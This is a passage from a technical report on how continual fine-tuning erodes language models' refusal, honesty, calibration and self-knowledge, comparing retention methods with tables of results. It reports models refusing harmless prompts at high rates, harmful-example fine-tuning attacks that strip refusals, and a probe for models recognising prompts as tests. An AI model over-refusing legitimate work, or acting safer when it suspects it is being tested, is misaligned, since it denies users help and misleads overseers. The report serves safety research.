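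On Llama, distillation preserved a different fault, which was refusing harmless prompts. The original model declined 72.4% of the harder harmless prompts, and the model trained to match its scores declined 74.9%. A developer should therefore copy the earlier model's scores to keep its conduct, but needs new answers to change it.

Training on stored answers seems to have taught Mistral to separate clear cases of harmful and harmless requests, while making it refuse most of the difficult ones. The selectivity score described earlier can be used to check this, if every response that wasn't harmful counts as a refusal. With XSTest, the score rises from 43.1 for the original model to 71.0 after training on stored answers, and using both signals gives 75.6. With the harder harmless prompts, the score falls from 34.9 to 32.6 after training on stored answers, so the model got no better at telling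 these prompts from harmful ones.

The two signals partly overlap. On Mistral, adding stored answers lowered attack success by 68.6 points without distillation, but by only 39.6 points with it. Distillation limited over-refusal but also prevented some useful refusals. With DER++ on Mistral, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in the buffer lowered over-refusal on the harder prompts by 11 to 15 points and raised attack success by 1 to 6 points in the two task orders tested.

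Tests of the new tasks would not reveal any of this. Mistral's final code completion score, for example, was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method, including no replay. A customer who tested only code completion could not distinguish a model that complied with 70% of harmful requests from one that refused two-thirds of difficult harmless ones.

The runs without replay had slightly fewer training steps than the replay runs, so the researchers repeated them with a matched number. Average attack success changed by at most 3.3 points, which is small compared with the main differences. One run each on Gemma-2-9B showed the same contrast between the signals. Stored answers raised over-refusal on the harder prompts from 79.0% to 91.6%, and stored scores raised it to 82.4%. Automated judges did all the scoring. The harmful requests were direct, so the results don't show how the models would cope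 with someone who adapts an attack to each refusal. The study didn't measure honesty.

### The order of tasks

Fine-tuning without replay left both models less safe in all six possible task orders, but the damage varied widely. The table shows attack success after the last task.

| Order of tasks | Mistral, no replay | Mistral, DER++ | Llama, no replay | Llama, DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 6.2% | 43.3% | 0.8% |
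| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 6.7% | 52.1% | 1.2% |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 6.2% | 33.8% | 0.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 8.8% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 8.3% | 24.6% | 0.8% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 8.3% | 19.6% | 2.1% |

Training on science questions last was worst for both models. The subject alone can't explain this, because Llama's attack success was only 10.4% when it learned science first, compared with an average of 47.7% when it learned science last. A developer who tests a dataset on a fresh copy of a model could therefore badly underestimate the damage it will do to a copy already updated twice.

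Damage also doesn't build up steadily. In the last order in the table, Mistral's attack success reached 72.9% after the second task, then fell to 57.9% after the code training, still above the original 52.1%. The tasks don't have to differ to cause damage. Training on three batches of code in succession raised attack success by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama. With DER++, the order made little difference to attack success, though Mistral's over-refusal on the harder prompts still ranged from 56.0% to 67.8%.

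### Protecting directions

Several recent methods use safety examples to find directions inside the model and then keep training away from them. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, apply this to a sequence of updates. Their 500 examples include harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers. For each layer's LoRA weights, they compute a Fisher matrix as AlignGuard-LoRA does, but from these safety examples instead of the new task. EWC keeps one importance value per weight, but this matrix can show that a particular combination of weights matters. The combinations with the largest effect are its leading eigenvectors. About eight of them accounted for 90% of the variation in a typical layer. SafeAnchor collects these in a matrix V and changes the task gradient to

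g′ = g − V Vᵀ g

This removes the task gradient's entire component along the protected directions. A-GEM changes the gradient only when the task and the stored examples conflict, whereas this projection also removes changes that would have helped, so SafeAnchor relaxes it in layers that matter less to safety. SafeAnchor also penalises changes in the model's output on the safety examples and recomputes the directions after each task. If the refusal rate on a separate set of 200 prompts falls by more than 5%, it replays safety examples for 200 steps.

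The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code. Its safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with ordinary LoRA, 52.1 with EWC, 64.8 with 10% safety data mixed in, and 85.2 with SafeAnchor. The projection was responsible for most of SafeAnchor's improvement. The order of the tasks barely mattered, unlike in the October 2026 study, and ordinary LoRA ended between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders. Both findings can be right because the studies used different tasks and safety measures.

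SafeAnchor's safety score averages the refusal rate on HarmBench, a measure of truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and the absence of bias on a set of questions about social groups. Guo and colleagues report only the average, which fell by 6.2 points, so the three scores fell by a combined 18.6. The TruthfulQA score could account for all of that drop, or even have fallen further if refusal improved, but it may also not have changed. The study doesn't report an over-refusal rate either, but blanket refusal is unlikely because conversational quality held up.

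AlignGuard-LoRA protects directions that its Fisher matrix ranks highly on the new task, as the discussion of definitions explained. Das and colleagues split each LoRA update into a part along those directions, ΔW_A, and a part for the task, ΔW_T. They penalise the first part by

λ_A ‖F^½ ΔW_A‖²

where λ_A sets the strength of the penalty and F is the Fisher matrix. In their two-dimensional example, the Fisher matrix has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, so changes of Δ₁ and Δ₂ cost 9Δ₁² + Δ₂². Further penalties limit the size of the task part and discourage the two parts from changing the same weights or pointing the same way.

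Das and colleagues report that a Llama 3 model correctly refused 91.3% of harmful prompts before it was trained to summarise, 71.4% after training with ordinary LoRA, and 92.3% after training with AlignGuard-LoRA. These figures would mean that AlignGuard-LoRA prevented any loss, which doesn't fit well with the paper's headline claim that it reduces lost safety by up to 50%. One of the paper's benchmarks, HELM, includes calibration, but the main text compares only overall HELM results. In their limitations, Das and colleagues acknowledge that keeping refusal isn't the same as comprehensive safety, and they list factual calibration and epistemic humility among the things left out.

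Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, work with activations instead of weights. They leave the original model frozen and train small add-ons that edit its activations at chosen layers. Before training, they find the group of directions that governs refusal in the original model, using the cone-shaped regions that earlier researchers had described. If the columns of B are those directions, P = BBᵀ picks out the part of any edit that falls among them. Training then minimises

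L = CE(task) + λ · average of ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

where h is an activation before the edit and h̃ is the same activation afterwards. The add-ons can change anything outside the refusal directions without paying this penalty.

The main test was fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. With LoRA, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 69% to 75% of the time across three benchmarks, compared with 0.9% to 2.0% with RefusalGuard. On Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 68% to 74% with LoRA and 1.3% to 3.0% with RefusalGuard. However, scores on ordinary tasks were lower with RefusalGuard. On school mathematics, Llama scored 67.0% with RefusalGuard and 76.0% with LoRA. The main results do not cover truthfulness or over-refusal.

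Asif and Amiri argue that fine-tuning weakens refusal by shifting the model's refusal directions. In the October 2026 study, however, similar shifts on Mistral came with opposite changes in refusal. Fine-tuning without replay rotated the refusal direction until its cosine similarity to the original was 0.737, and attack success rose to 69.6%. Training on stored answers rotated it about as far, to 0.718, but attack success fell to 1.0%. On Llama, removing the refusal direction eliminated 71% of refusals after training with DER but only 6% after training on stored answers, so refusal depended much less on the direction in the second case. Keeping a refusal direction may be one good way to preserve refusal, but a model can lose the direction and refuse more than before.

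### Why protecting refusal need not protect honesty

A model with two weights can show what a projection does to content outside its examples. Suppose the gradient of the refusal error is r = (1, 0), so refusal gets worse when the first weight rises. The gradient of the task error is t = (−1, −1), so training on the task raises both weights. With a learning rate of η, one ordinary step changes the weights by (η, η), which lowers the task error by 2η and raises the refusal error by η.

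The dot product of r and t is −1, so A-GEM steps in. It changes the task gradient to

t′ = (−1, −1) − (−1)(1, 0) = (0, −1)

The next step changes the weights by (0, η) and leaves the refusal error unchanged. The honesty error rises by the dot product of this change with the honesty gradient, h, which the method never computes. The table gives this rise for three possible values of h. The projected step lowers the task error by only η, half as much as an ordinary step, so the last column shows the effect of two projected steps.

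| Honesty gradient | One ordinary step | One projected step | Two projected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4η | 0.8η | 1.6η |
| (0, 1) | 1η | 1η | 2η |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.2η | 0.8η | 1.6η |

In the first row, honesty and refusal depend on the first weight in a similar way, so protecting refusal also partly protects honesty at each step. In the second row, they have nothing in common, and the projection makes no difference. In the third row, raising the first weight helped honesty and offset most of the damage from the second weight. The projection removes that benefit and quadruples the damage per step.

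The general rule is that the projection changes the rise in the honesty error by

η (t·r)(r·h) / ‖r‖²

The method acts only when t·r is negative, so it helps honesty at each step only when r·h is positive. Even then, the benefit can disappear if training continues until the model has learned the task equally well, as the last column shows. These figures hold for small steps, while the gradients stay roughly constant.

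We don't know which row is closest to a real model, because none of these studies reports the angle between refusal and honesty gradients in its main results. Two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are usually almost at right angles, which would favour the second row. But "I can't help with that" and "I don't know" share some wording, so training on either could well affect the other.

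A developer could add honesty examples and project the task update away from both gradients. In the two-weight model, that would leave no direction for the task update unless the two gradients lay along the same line. A large model has far more directions available, but protecting some of them can still reduce performance on new tasks. When Guo and colleagues protected enough directions to cover 95% of the variation instead of 90%, the safety score rose from 85.2 to 85.9 and the average score on the new tasks fell from 61.4 to 59.8.

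### What a wider buffer would have to contain

The buffers and example sets in these studies contain refusals and, in some cases, helpful answers to harmless prompts. A developer who wanted to use the same methods to protect norms, honesty and self-knowledge would need examples of those too, and some are much harder to write than others.

Norms are fairly easy to write as prompts and answers, provided the examples call for action as well as judgement. The hospital could use the misleading memo about employees' diagnoses as a prompt, with an answer that withholds the diagnosis and explains why. Covering all the norms is harder. Baines and colleagues found that models applied written rules less often after training on examples that illustrated only some of them, so the buffer should include cases for every rule the developer cares about. People also disagree about some norms, and the person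 who writes the answers decides which view the model is taught.

Examples of honesty about completed work are also easy to write. The prompt can include a log showing that an agent skipped a test or that a command failed, and the right answer reports this accurately. Anyone can check the answer against the log, whichever model wrote the answer.

Stored examples of honesty about the limits of knowledge can become wrong after an update. Whether "I don't know" is the right answer depends on the model's weights as well as the prompt, whereas the right response to a request for help with poisoning depends only on the prompt.

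The hospital could store questions with checked facts instead of finished responses, and use them for a short round of refusal-aware instruction tuning after each update. It would then need to test the model again, because that training may change what the model can answer. The buffer would need plenty of questions the model should answer, or the model could end up declining nearly everything, as happened with replay on FalseQA.

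Stored scores don't solve this problem. If the earlier assistant gave the old dose of a drug a probability of 80%, DER would pull the updated assistant back towards confidence in a dose that is now wrong. The scores could still be useful for questions the update doesn't affect, if the developer can identify them. The developer couldn't also use the same examples for calibration replay, because its questions have to be kept out of training.

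Self-knowledge includes both the easiest and the hardest examples. The answer to "Can you see my chart?" stays the same until the hospital connects the assistant to its records. But the answer to "How often do you give in when a doctor insists?" can change with each update, so the hospital would have to measure the rate again every time. Training the model on the result could also change the habit, as Blandfort and Pawar found. A model's accurate knowledge of its own behaviour is therefore the least suited of all this content to a buffer of prompts and answers.

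The size of the buffer may be less of a problem than the work of filling it. When Alssum and colleagues cut DER's store from 250 safety examples to 50, attack success on the mathematics task rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%, even though a tenth of the task data was harmful. If that holds for other models, a developer could use most of a small buffer for examples of norms and honesty without weakening refusal much.

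## Retention methods that limit change in general

Some retention methods restrict how much an update can change the model, whatever the change would affect. They don't depend on someone choosing what to protect, as a buffer of safety examples does, so they might preserve habits that nobody has written down.

The simplest version adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values:

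L = CE(task) + λ ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Penalizing the distance between a model's fine-tuned and original weights is like elastic weight consolidation (EWC) with every weight treated as equally important. But this distance is a poor guide to how much the model's behavior changes, since LLaMa-2-7B-Chat lost nearly all its refusals in ten training steps. Newer methods identify the training examples or steps that do the most damage.

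### Leaving out examples with large gradients

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds on elasticity, a theory Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024. The theory compares a model to an object held by springs, one for each dataset it has learned from, with stronger springs for larger datasets. There is far more pretraining data than safety data, so when later training disturbs the model, it tends to return towards its pretrained behaviour, which doesn't include a habit of refusing.

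Bach and colleagues suspected that some training examples undo more of a model's safety training than others. An example has a large gradient when the safety-trained model gives its answer a low probability. If safety training made the answer improbable, learning that answer will undo some of the training.

To test this, they trained copies of two chat models on different fifths of Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows attack success and two distances measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move further apart.

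| Model | Training examples | Attack success | Distance from pretrained model | Distance from safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 2.1% | | |
| | Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| | Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | None | 3.2% | | |
| | Largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
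| | Gradients near the median | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Examples with large gradients did the most damage and left both models closest to their pretrained versions. This fits the theory, although LLaMA stayed much nearer to the safety-trained model than to the pretrained one. More direct evidence is weak. The researchers checked whether large gradients point from the safety-trained weights back towards the pretrained ones. Large gradients did so slightly more than moderate ones in parts of the last layer (a cosine similarity of 0.104 against 0.102 for LLaMA), and there was no difference in the middle layers.

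In an audit of 10,000 Dolly examples, answers in the large-gradient group averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the moderate group, and many came from classification or factual questions. Chat models tend to write paragraphs, so they assign low probability to a one-word answer, which can produce a large gradient. A large gradient may therefore mark a short answer more often than a conflict with safety training. "I don't know" is also short and often improbable, so a filter that removes large-gradient examples might remove some that teach honesty.

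The filter works on one batch of training examples at a time:

1. Calculate the model's error on each example, and drop those more than one standard deviation from the average. About 68% remain.
2. Calculate the length of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. Train on the examples closest to the median length, up to a fifth of the original batch.

This takes about half as much time again as ordinary fine-tuning, and it needs no safety examples.

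### Refusal and truthfulness under the filter

In the main experiment, Bach and colleagues trained three chat models on Dolly, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table gives attack success on AdvBench and the score on TruthfulQA, both averaged over the four stages and three runs. O-LoRA is a version of LoRA that keeps each task's update at right angles to the earlier ones. The KL penalty penalizes the model for giving probabilities that differ from the original model's.

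| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen2.5-7B: TruthfulQA | LLaMA-3.1-8B: attack success | LLaMA-3.1-8B: TruthfulQA | Qwen3-4B: attack success | Qwen3-4B: TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 38.2 | 44.2% | 37.8 | 16.6% | 39.7 |
| Random fifth of the data | 31.1% | 38.4 | 31.9% | 38.6 | 11.8% | 40.1 |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 37.8 | 43.6% | 38.6 | 17.8% | 39.7 |
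| EWC | 17.4% | 38.1 | 40.2% | 38.0 | 14.1% | 40.5 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 42.9 | 23.3% | 40.0 | 6.8% | 42.3 |
| Gradients near the median | 10.2% | 42.5 | 18.3% | 41.5 | 6.0% | 42.8 |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 50.2 | 13.3% | 45.5 | 3.0% | 48.6 |

The filter cut attack success by more than half in every model and raised TruthfulQA by three to four points, although it used no information about either. Training on less data explains only part of this, as the random fifth shows. Choosing the smallest gradients improved both measures further but lowered scores on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

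The method did not keep the models as safe as they were before any fine-tuning, when attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time on Qwen2.5 and 3.2% on LLaMA. Bach and colleagues don't give the original TruthfulQA scores, so we can't tell from the table how much truthfulness the models lost. They also don't report over-refusal. They put Dolly first partly to reduce excessive refusals, and a method that keeps a model close to the original may work against that aim.

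The paper claims that EWC "notably worsens safety" on LLaMA, citing 40.2% against 44.2% for ordinary fine-tuning, but this is a mistake because a lower rate is better. The difference is also small compared with the standard deviations (11.8 and 22.5 points). On the HarmBench requests, EWC did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, at 31.0% against 27.8%, while the filter reached 5.0%. Together, these results suggest that EWC did little for LLaMA. In this study, it protected weights that mattered to the tasks, without the safety examples that other studies have given it. On Qwen2.5, it halved attack success but left truthfulness unchanged, so resistance to attacks and truthfulness don't always improve together.

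The order of tasks also mattered. In two other orders, the attack success rate against LLaMA was only 1.0% and 0.8% with the filter. With a random fifth of the data it was 7.8% and 15.5%, so those orders weakened the model's safety less even without the filter.

The filter also made the models learn less medicine. The table shows how much each model's score on the medical exam changed during training on medical questions.

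| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +4.0 | +1.1 | +3.9 |
| Random fifth of the data | +2.8 | +1.3 | +3.1 |
| Gradients near the median | +2.0 | −0.8 | +0.4 |

After medical training with the filter, Qwen3 scored 67.4% in mathematics, compared with 44.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, but it had learned almost no medicine. The filter does better on the paper's average over all tasks because that average includes the mathematics score. It would be a poor choice for the hospital, since a revised dose is the kind of short, surprising answer that the filter tends to remove.

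### Taking smaller steps when the error is high

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly object to methods that give less weight to difficult text, because new names and facts are always difficult for a model that hasn't been trained on them. Their method, FINCH, trains on all the text and changes the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

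The rule comes from a limit on how much one step can damage old content. A step moves the weights by the learning rate η times the gradient, so a small step can raise the error on old content by at most a constant times η times the gradient's length. The gradient's length is itself at most a constant times the square root of the current error L, because it depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the right answers. Together these give

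rise in old error ≤ C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

For small steps the first term dominates. To hold it constant throughout training, one sets η = κ / √L, where κ is the chosen level. In practice FINCH uses

η = min(η_base / √(L̄ + ε), η_max)

Here L̄ is a running average of the error, ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, and η_max caps the learning rate at 0.00005. If η_base is 0.00001, an average error of 4 gives a learning rate of 0.000005, an error of 1 gives 0.00001, and an error of 0.25 gives 0.00002. Ordinary schedules do roughly the opposite. After a short warm-up, they use large steps early, when the error is high, and small ones at the end.

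The limit covers all previously learned content, including refusals, but it's only an upper bound. A step well below it could still do most of its damage to one habit. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments use AdamW, a more complex optimiser.

Prashant and colleagues tested two models on three new tasks: facts about 200 fictional authors, university chemistry, and following instructions in Galician. On the facts, Qwen3-4B reached 83.3% with FINCH and 83.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. Its average score on four general benchmarks rose by 0.1 points with FINCH and fell by 9.6 points with ordinary fine-tuning. Across all six combinations of model and task, they report 93% less forgetting with FINCH. Counting only the losses, so that a gain in one combination cannot offset them, gives 91%.

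They also measured Qwen3-4B's truthfulness, calibration, and ability to spot made-up answers (HaluEval). The table shows changes from the original model, in points. A higher Brier score means worse calibration.

| New task | Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional authors | Ordinary fine-tuning | −13.9 | −9.8 | +14.7 |
| | FINCH | −2.6 | +3.3 | +9.1 |
| Chemistry | Ordinary fine-tuning | −5.9 | −15.3 | +1.4 |
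| | FINCH | +0.2 | −0.6 | +2.6 |
| Galician | Ordinary fine-tuning | −7.8 | −18.8 | +6.2 |
| | FINCH | −4.0 | +6.7 | +3.3 |

For the last column, the model answered TruthfulQA questions and gave its confidence in each answer. The column shows the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, multiplied by 100.

The Brier score gets worse both when a model becomes less accurate and when its confidence matches its accuracy less well, so FINCH's 9.1 may look better than it is. If a model always stated 90% confidence, each extra wrong answer would replace a squared difference of 0.01 with one of 0.81. Losing 13.9 points of accuracy would then raise its Brier score by about 11 points, while losing 2.6 would raise it by only about 2. This is a rough guide, because real models vary their confidence and the prompt that asks for confidence may produce different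 answers. But it suggests that most of the damage under ordinary fine-tuning could have come from lost accuracy, while most of the damage under FINCH came from confidence matching accuracy less well. In chemistry, FINCH kept its accuracy and still did worse on the Brier score than ordinary fine-tuning.

Cruder limits were less effective. On the fictional authors, truthfulness still fell by 12.0 points and the Brier score rose by 13.6 with a penalty on the distance between weights. With LoRA, truthfulness fell by 16.4 points and the Brier score rose by 14.9, slightly worse than training every weight. Clipping, which shortens long gradients, hardly reduced forgetting until the limit was so strict that the model learned much less. Bach and colleagues also found that clipping barely improved refusal. AdamW may explain this, because it already rescales each step according to the size of recent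 gradients and so cancels much of the effect of clipping.

Prashant and colleagues mention weakened safety as one of the known harms of forgetting, but they did not test refusal, and none of their benchmarks contains harmful requests. FINCH's good results on general knowledge and truthfulness therefore don't show that it would prevent the kind of collapse Bach and colleagues measured.

### Learning from a teacher that can see the answer

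Self-distillation limits change by having the model learn from itself. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), one model plays two parts. The student sees only the question, while the teacher, with the same weights, also sees a demonstration of a good answer. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's at every word:

Σₜ KL(student's probabilities at t ‖ teacher's probabilities at t)

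SDFT trains a model on text and targets that the model produces itself, apart from the influence of the demonstration. An update therefore requires less change than copying someone else's answers would. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work by Shenfeld and colleagues showed that SDFT prevents models from forgetting their skills over a sequence of tasks, and examines whether it also preserves calibration.

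Each model had to end its response with a confidence score, such as "Confidence: 0.85". The student learns this score from the teacher along with the rest of the response, but the teacher has a demonstration that shows it the answer. Suppose the model gets a certain kind of question right 40% of the time alone and 95% of the time with a demonstration. The teacher can justify a confidence near 95%. The student learns to give the same number, even though it has to answer without the demonstration.

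The paper gives a proof that this bias is systematic. Without the demonstration, the best possible estimate of success is the student's own success rate. Demonstrations come from good answers, so on average they raise the teacher's rate above the student's, and the copied confidence is too high. A demonstration also narrows the range of answers that the teacher considers, by an amount that information theory can state exactly:

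H(A | X, Z) = H(A | X) − I(A; Z | X)

H is uncertainty about the answer A, X is the question, Z is the demonstration, and I is the information that the demonstration adds. Training pushes the student towards the smaller uncertainty on the left, although the student has only X.

The proposed repair, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), changes only the confidence score. For each question, the student writes several responses, eight in the main experiments, and a checker marks them. If three of the eight are right, the target score is 0.375. The method replaces the scores in both the student's response and the teacher's demonstration with this target, then trains as before. Because the score comes after the answer, the student still learns the answer's wording from the teacher.

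The next table shows Qwen3-8B's results on chemistry questions. "Ranking" is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer had strictly higher confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error (ECE) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 89.7% | 0.587 | 0.307 |
| SDFT, chemistry only | 49.1% | 97.2% | 0.486 | 0.387 |
| SDFT, tool use then chemistry | 46.2% | 96.8% | 0.513 | 0.230 |
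| CaOPD, chemistry only | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.266 | 0.599 |
| CaOPD, tool use then chemistry | 48.6% | 43.8% | 0.126 | 0.662 |

Zhang, Peng and colleagues describe the third row as "calibration forgetting", but the original model had little good calibration to forget. It was already badly overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.587, compared with 0.513 after both rounds of SDFT. SDFT mostly preserved this overconfidence, as confidence rose further and accuracy rose only slightly more. Confidence did become worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In the paper's tool-use results after sequential training, the ranking score fell to zero, so no right answer had higher confidence than any wrong one.

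The values 0.513 and 0.126 also come from chemistry, the second task the models learned. They measure how well calibration holds up when training continues, but not whether the models stay calibrated on the first task.

CaOPD did much better because it calculated a new confidence target from the student's current abilities. This also avoids the problem with stored "I don't know" examples, which go out of date as the model learns. The method needs questions with checkable answers, but when the researchers compared the student's responses with the teacher's instead of using a checker, calibration error on chemistry rose only from 0.266 to 0.271.

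The CaOPD paper argues that the model learns a general skill of judging its own uncertainty, but the evidence for this is mixed. When a model trained only on tool use answered chemistry questions, its calibration error was 0.358 with CaOPD and 0.599 with SDFT. The ranking scores were almost the same, at 0.348 and 0.353. CaOPD had made the model less confident in general, and by more than it needed to (33.4% confidence for 44.3% accuracy), without improving how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

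### For and against a general limit

The next table compares these methods on the four kinds of content. "Protected" means better than ordinary fine-tuning in every comparison the studies report, which is a much lower standard than keeping the model as it was. The self-distillation study has no such comparison, so in its two rows "protected" means that no reported calibration measure was worse after sequential training than in the original model.

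| Method | Refusal | Norm knowledge | Honesty | Self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients near the median | Measured and protected | Not measured | Truthfulness: measured and protected. Calibration: not measured | Not measured |
| O-LoRA | Measured and protected | Not measured | Truthfulness: measured and protected. Calibration: not measured | Not measured |
| EWC | Measured and not protected | Not measured | Truthfulness: measured and not protected. Calibration: not measured | Not measured |
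| KL penalty | Measured and not protected | Not measured | Truthfulness: measured and not protected. Calibration: not measured | Not measured |
| Penalty on distance between weights | Not measured | Not measured | Truthfulness and calibration: measured and not protected | Not measured |
| FINCH | Not measured | Not measured | Truthfulness: measured and protected. Calibration: measured and not protected | Not measured |
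| Self-distillation (SDFT) | Not measured | Not measured | Calibration: measured and not protected | Not measured |
| Self-distillation with trained confidence (CaOPD) | Not measured | Not measured | Calibration: measured and protected | Not measured |

The FINCH experiments came closer to testing knowledge of norms than refusal, honesty or self-knowledge, because they used MMLU, which includes sections on moral disputes and business ethics. However, Prashant and colleagues report only the total MMLU score.

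A general limit on change can help with several things at once. Filtering by gradient improved refusal, truthfulness and retention of mathematics, and FINCH improved truthfulness and general knowledge. A general limit might also help with self-knowledge, which is hard to store as examples, though none of these studies tested this. If the hospital's assistant has learned that it gives in to pressure in 5% of cases, an update that hardly changes its behaviour will leave that figure roughly accurate.

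The evidence against limiting change in general includes Qwen2.5's results with the filter, where average attack success was still nearly five times its original level. Bach and colleagues describe earlier research which found that random changes to a model's weights do little harm to safety up to a point, after which safety collapses abruptly. Limiting the size of the changes makes sense if the model is not yet close to that point, but fine-tuning isn't random, and a limit that ignores direction can't single out the changes that lead most quickly to collapse. The KL penalty may have failed for a similar reason. If it compares outputs only on the new task's text, it can keep the model's answers about guidelines steady while doing very little to preserve how the model answers a poisoner.

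A general limit on change also preserves faults. SDFT kept Qwen3-8B's overconfidence, and matching stored scores kept Llama's tendency to refuse harmless prompts. Developers could reasonably repair the faults they have measured before the update, but that doesn't help with content that was right before the update and should now change, such as the old dose of a drug.

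## Testing an updated model for all four kinds

Published results for a retention method come from particular models and datasets, and most studies leave out at least two of the four kinds of content. A developer who wants to know what an update did to a model therefore has to test that model against its earlier version, in this order:

1. Freeze the tests. Choose the prompts, the scoring rules and the results that would block a release, and keep the prompts out of the training data.
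2. Run the old model on the tests and save its responses and, where possible, its activations.
3. Update the model and keep a copy of the old weights.
4. Run the new model on the same tests with the same settings.
5. Diagnose each loss by finding out whether the information has gone or the model has stopped using it.
6. Release the model, or repair it and go back to step 4.

Choosing the tests comes first because the choice can decide the result. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on school mathematics and gave it harmful prompts from four benchmarks. By the end of training, its rate of harmful responses was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent. A developer who chose the benchmark afterwards could have reported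 that the model had become either safer or less safe.

The hospital can settle everything in advance except which questions the assistant should answer with "I don't know", because that depends on the updated assistant. It should also hold back a second set of prompts to use after any repair, because a repair can fix the failures the hospital has seen without fixing the tendency that caused them.

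### Measures for each kind

| Kind | Behaviour | Inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Attack success rate and over-refusal rate | Harmfulness probe and refusal direction, both saved from the old model |
| Norm knowledge | Accuracy on moral judgements, plus requests that require the model to apply a norm | Probe that separates moral from neutral text |
| Honesty | Rates of declining answerable and unanswerable questions, plus a Brier score | Probe for answerable questions, saved from the old model |
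| Self-knowledge | Gap between how often the model says it does something and how often it does it | No established measure |

Reblitz-Richardson finds the refusal direction by contrasting requests that a model refuses with requests that it carries out. An update that removes nearly all refusals would leave too few refused requests for this comparison, so the developer should save the direction before updating the model.

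A probe can assess oversight awareness by estimating how strongly the model represents the prompts as tests. If this estimate rises after the update, good results on the behavioural tests are weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### An audit of reasoning models

The broadest published comparison of this kind is *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026). It compares reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the ordinary chat models it treats as their baselines. It covers models trained by fine-tuning on written reasoning, by reinforcement learning, and by distillation, which here means training a smaller model on a stronger model's reasoning.

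The audit tested six areas: refusal of harmful requests, toxic language, stereotyping, ethics, privacy, and questions about events after the models' training. In this report's terms, these cover refusal, several norms and one part of honesty, but not calibration or self-knowledge.

It still covers more than most earlier evaluations. Kini and colleagues list 16 earlier model reports and papers and mark which of the six areas each one tested. Nine tested only safety, three tested no area, and none of the 16 tested ethics. They did not count tests outside the six areas, such as tests for deception.

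The next table gives averages for each route, in per cent. In the privacy test, the prompt contained personal data and three examples of refusing to reveal such data.

| Measure | Chat models | Fine-tuning on reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped responses | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Private data revealed | 22.4 | 82.7 | 14.0 | 5.1 |
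| Declined, questions from 2023 | 12.4 | 73.6 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Declined, questions from late 2025 | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |

No route was best at everything. Distillation greatly reduced leaks of private data but doubled stereotyping. Kini and colleagues tested refusal only on distilled models, where the safety score fell from 80% to 20%. Their headline chart combines the worst results from different routes, so it doesn't describe any single model.

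The last two rows test honesty about the limits of knowledge, since the models should know more about 2023 than about late 2025. The chat models declined the later questions 12 points more often than the earlier ones. The gap was only 4 points for the models fine-tuned on reasoning, because they declined most questions about both periods.

### Scoring the questions a model declines

In the ethics test, the models judged 1,000 short scenarios as "wrong" or "not wrong". Kini and colleagues report that fine-tuning on reasoning lowered accuracy from 59.14% to 25.72% and raised the refusal rate from 0.52% to 82.73%. They can't have counted refusals as errors, because the models answered only 17.27% of the questions.

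The appendix lists the accuracy of the smallest fine-tuned model, which declined every question, as "nan" ("not a number"). A program produces this when it divides zero by zero. The model with 7 billion weights answered 277 questions, and its accuracy of 19.49% matches 54 right answers. The one with 14 billion answered 241, and its 31.95% matches 77 right answers. The average of these two percentages is 25.72%. So the accuracy covers only answered questions and leaves out the smallest model, while the refusal rate includes it.

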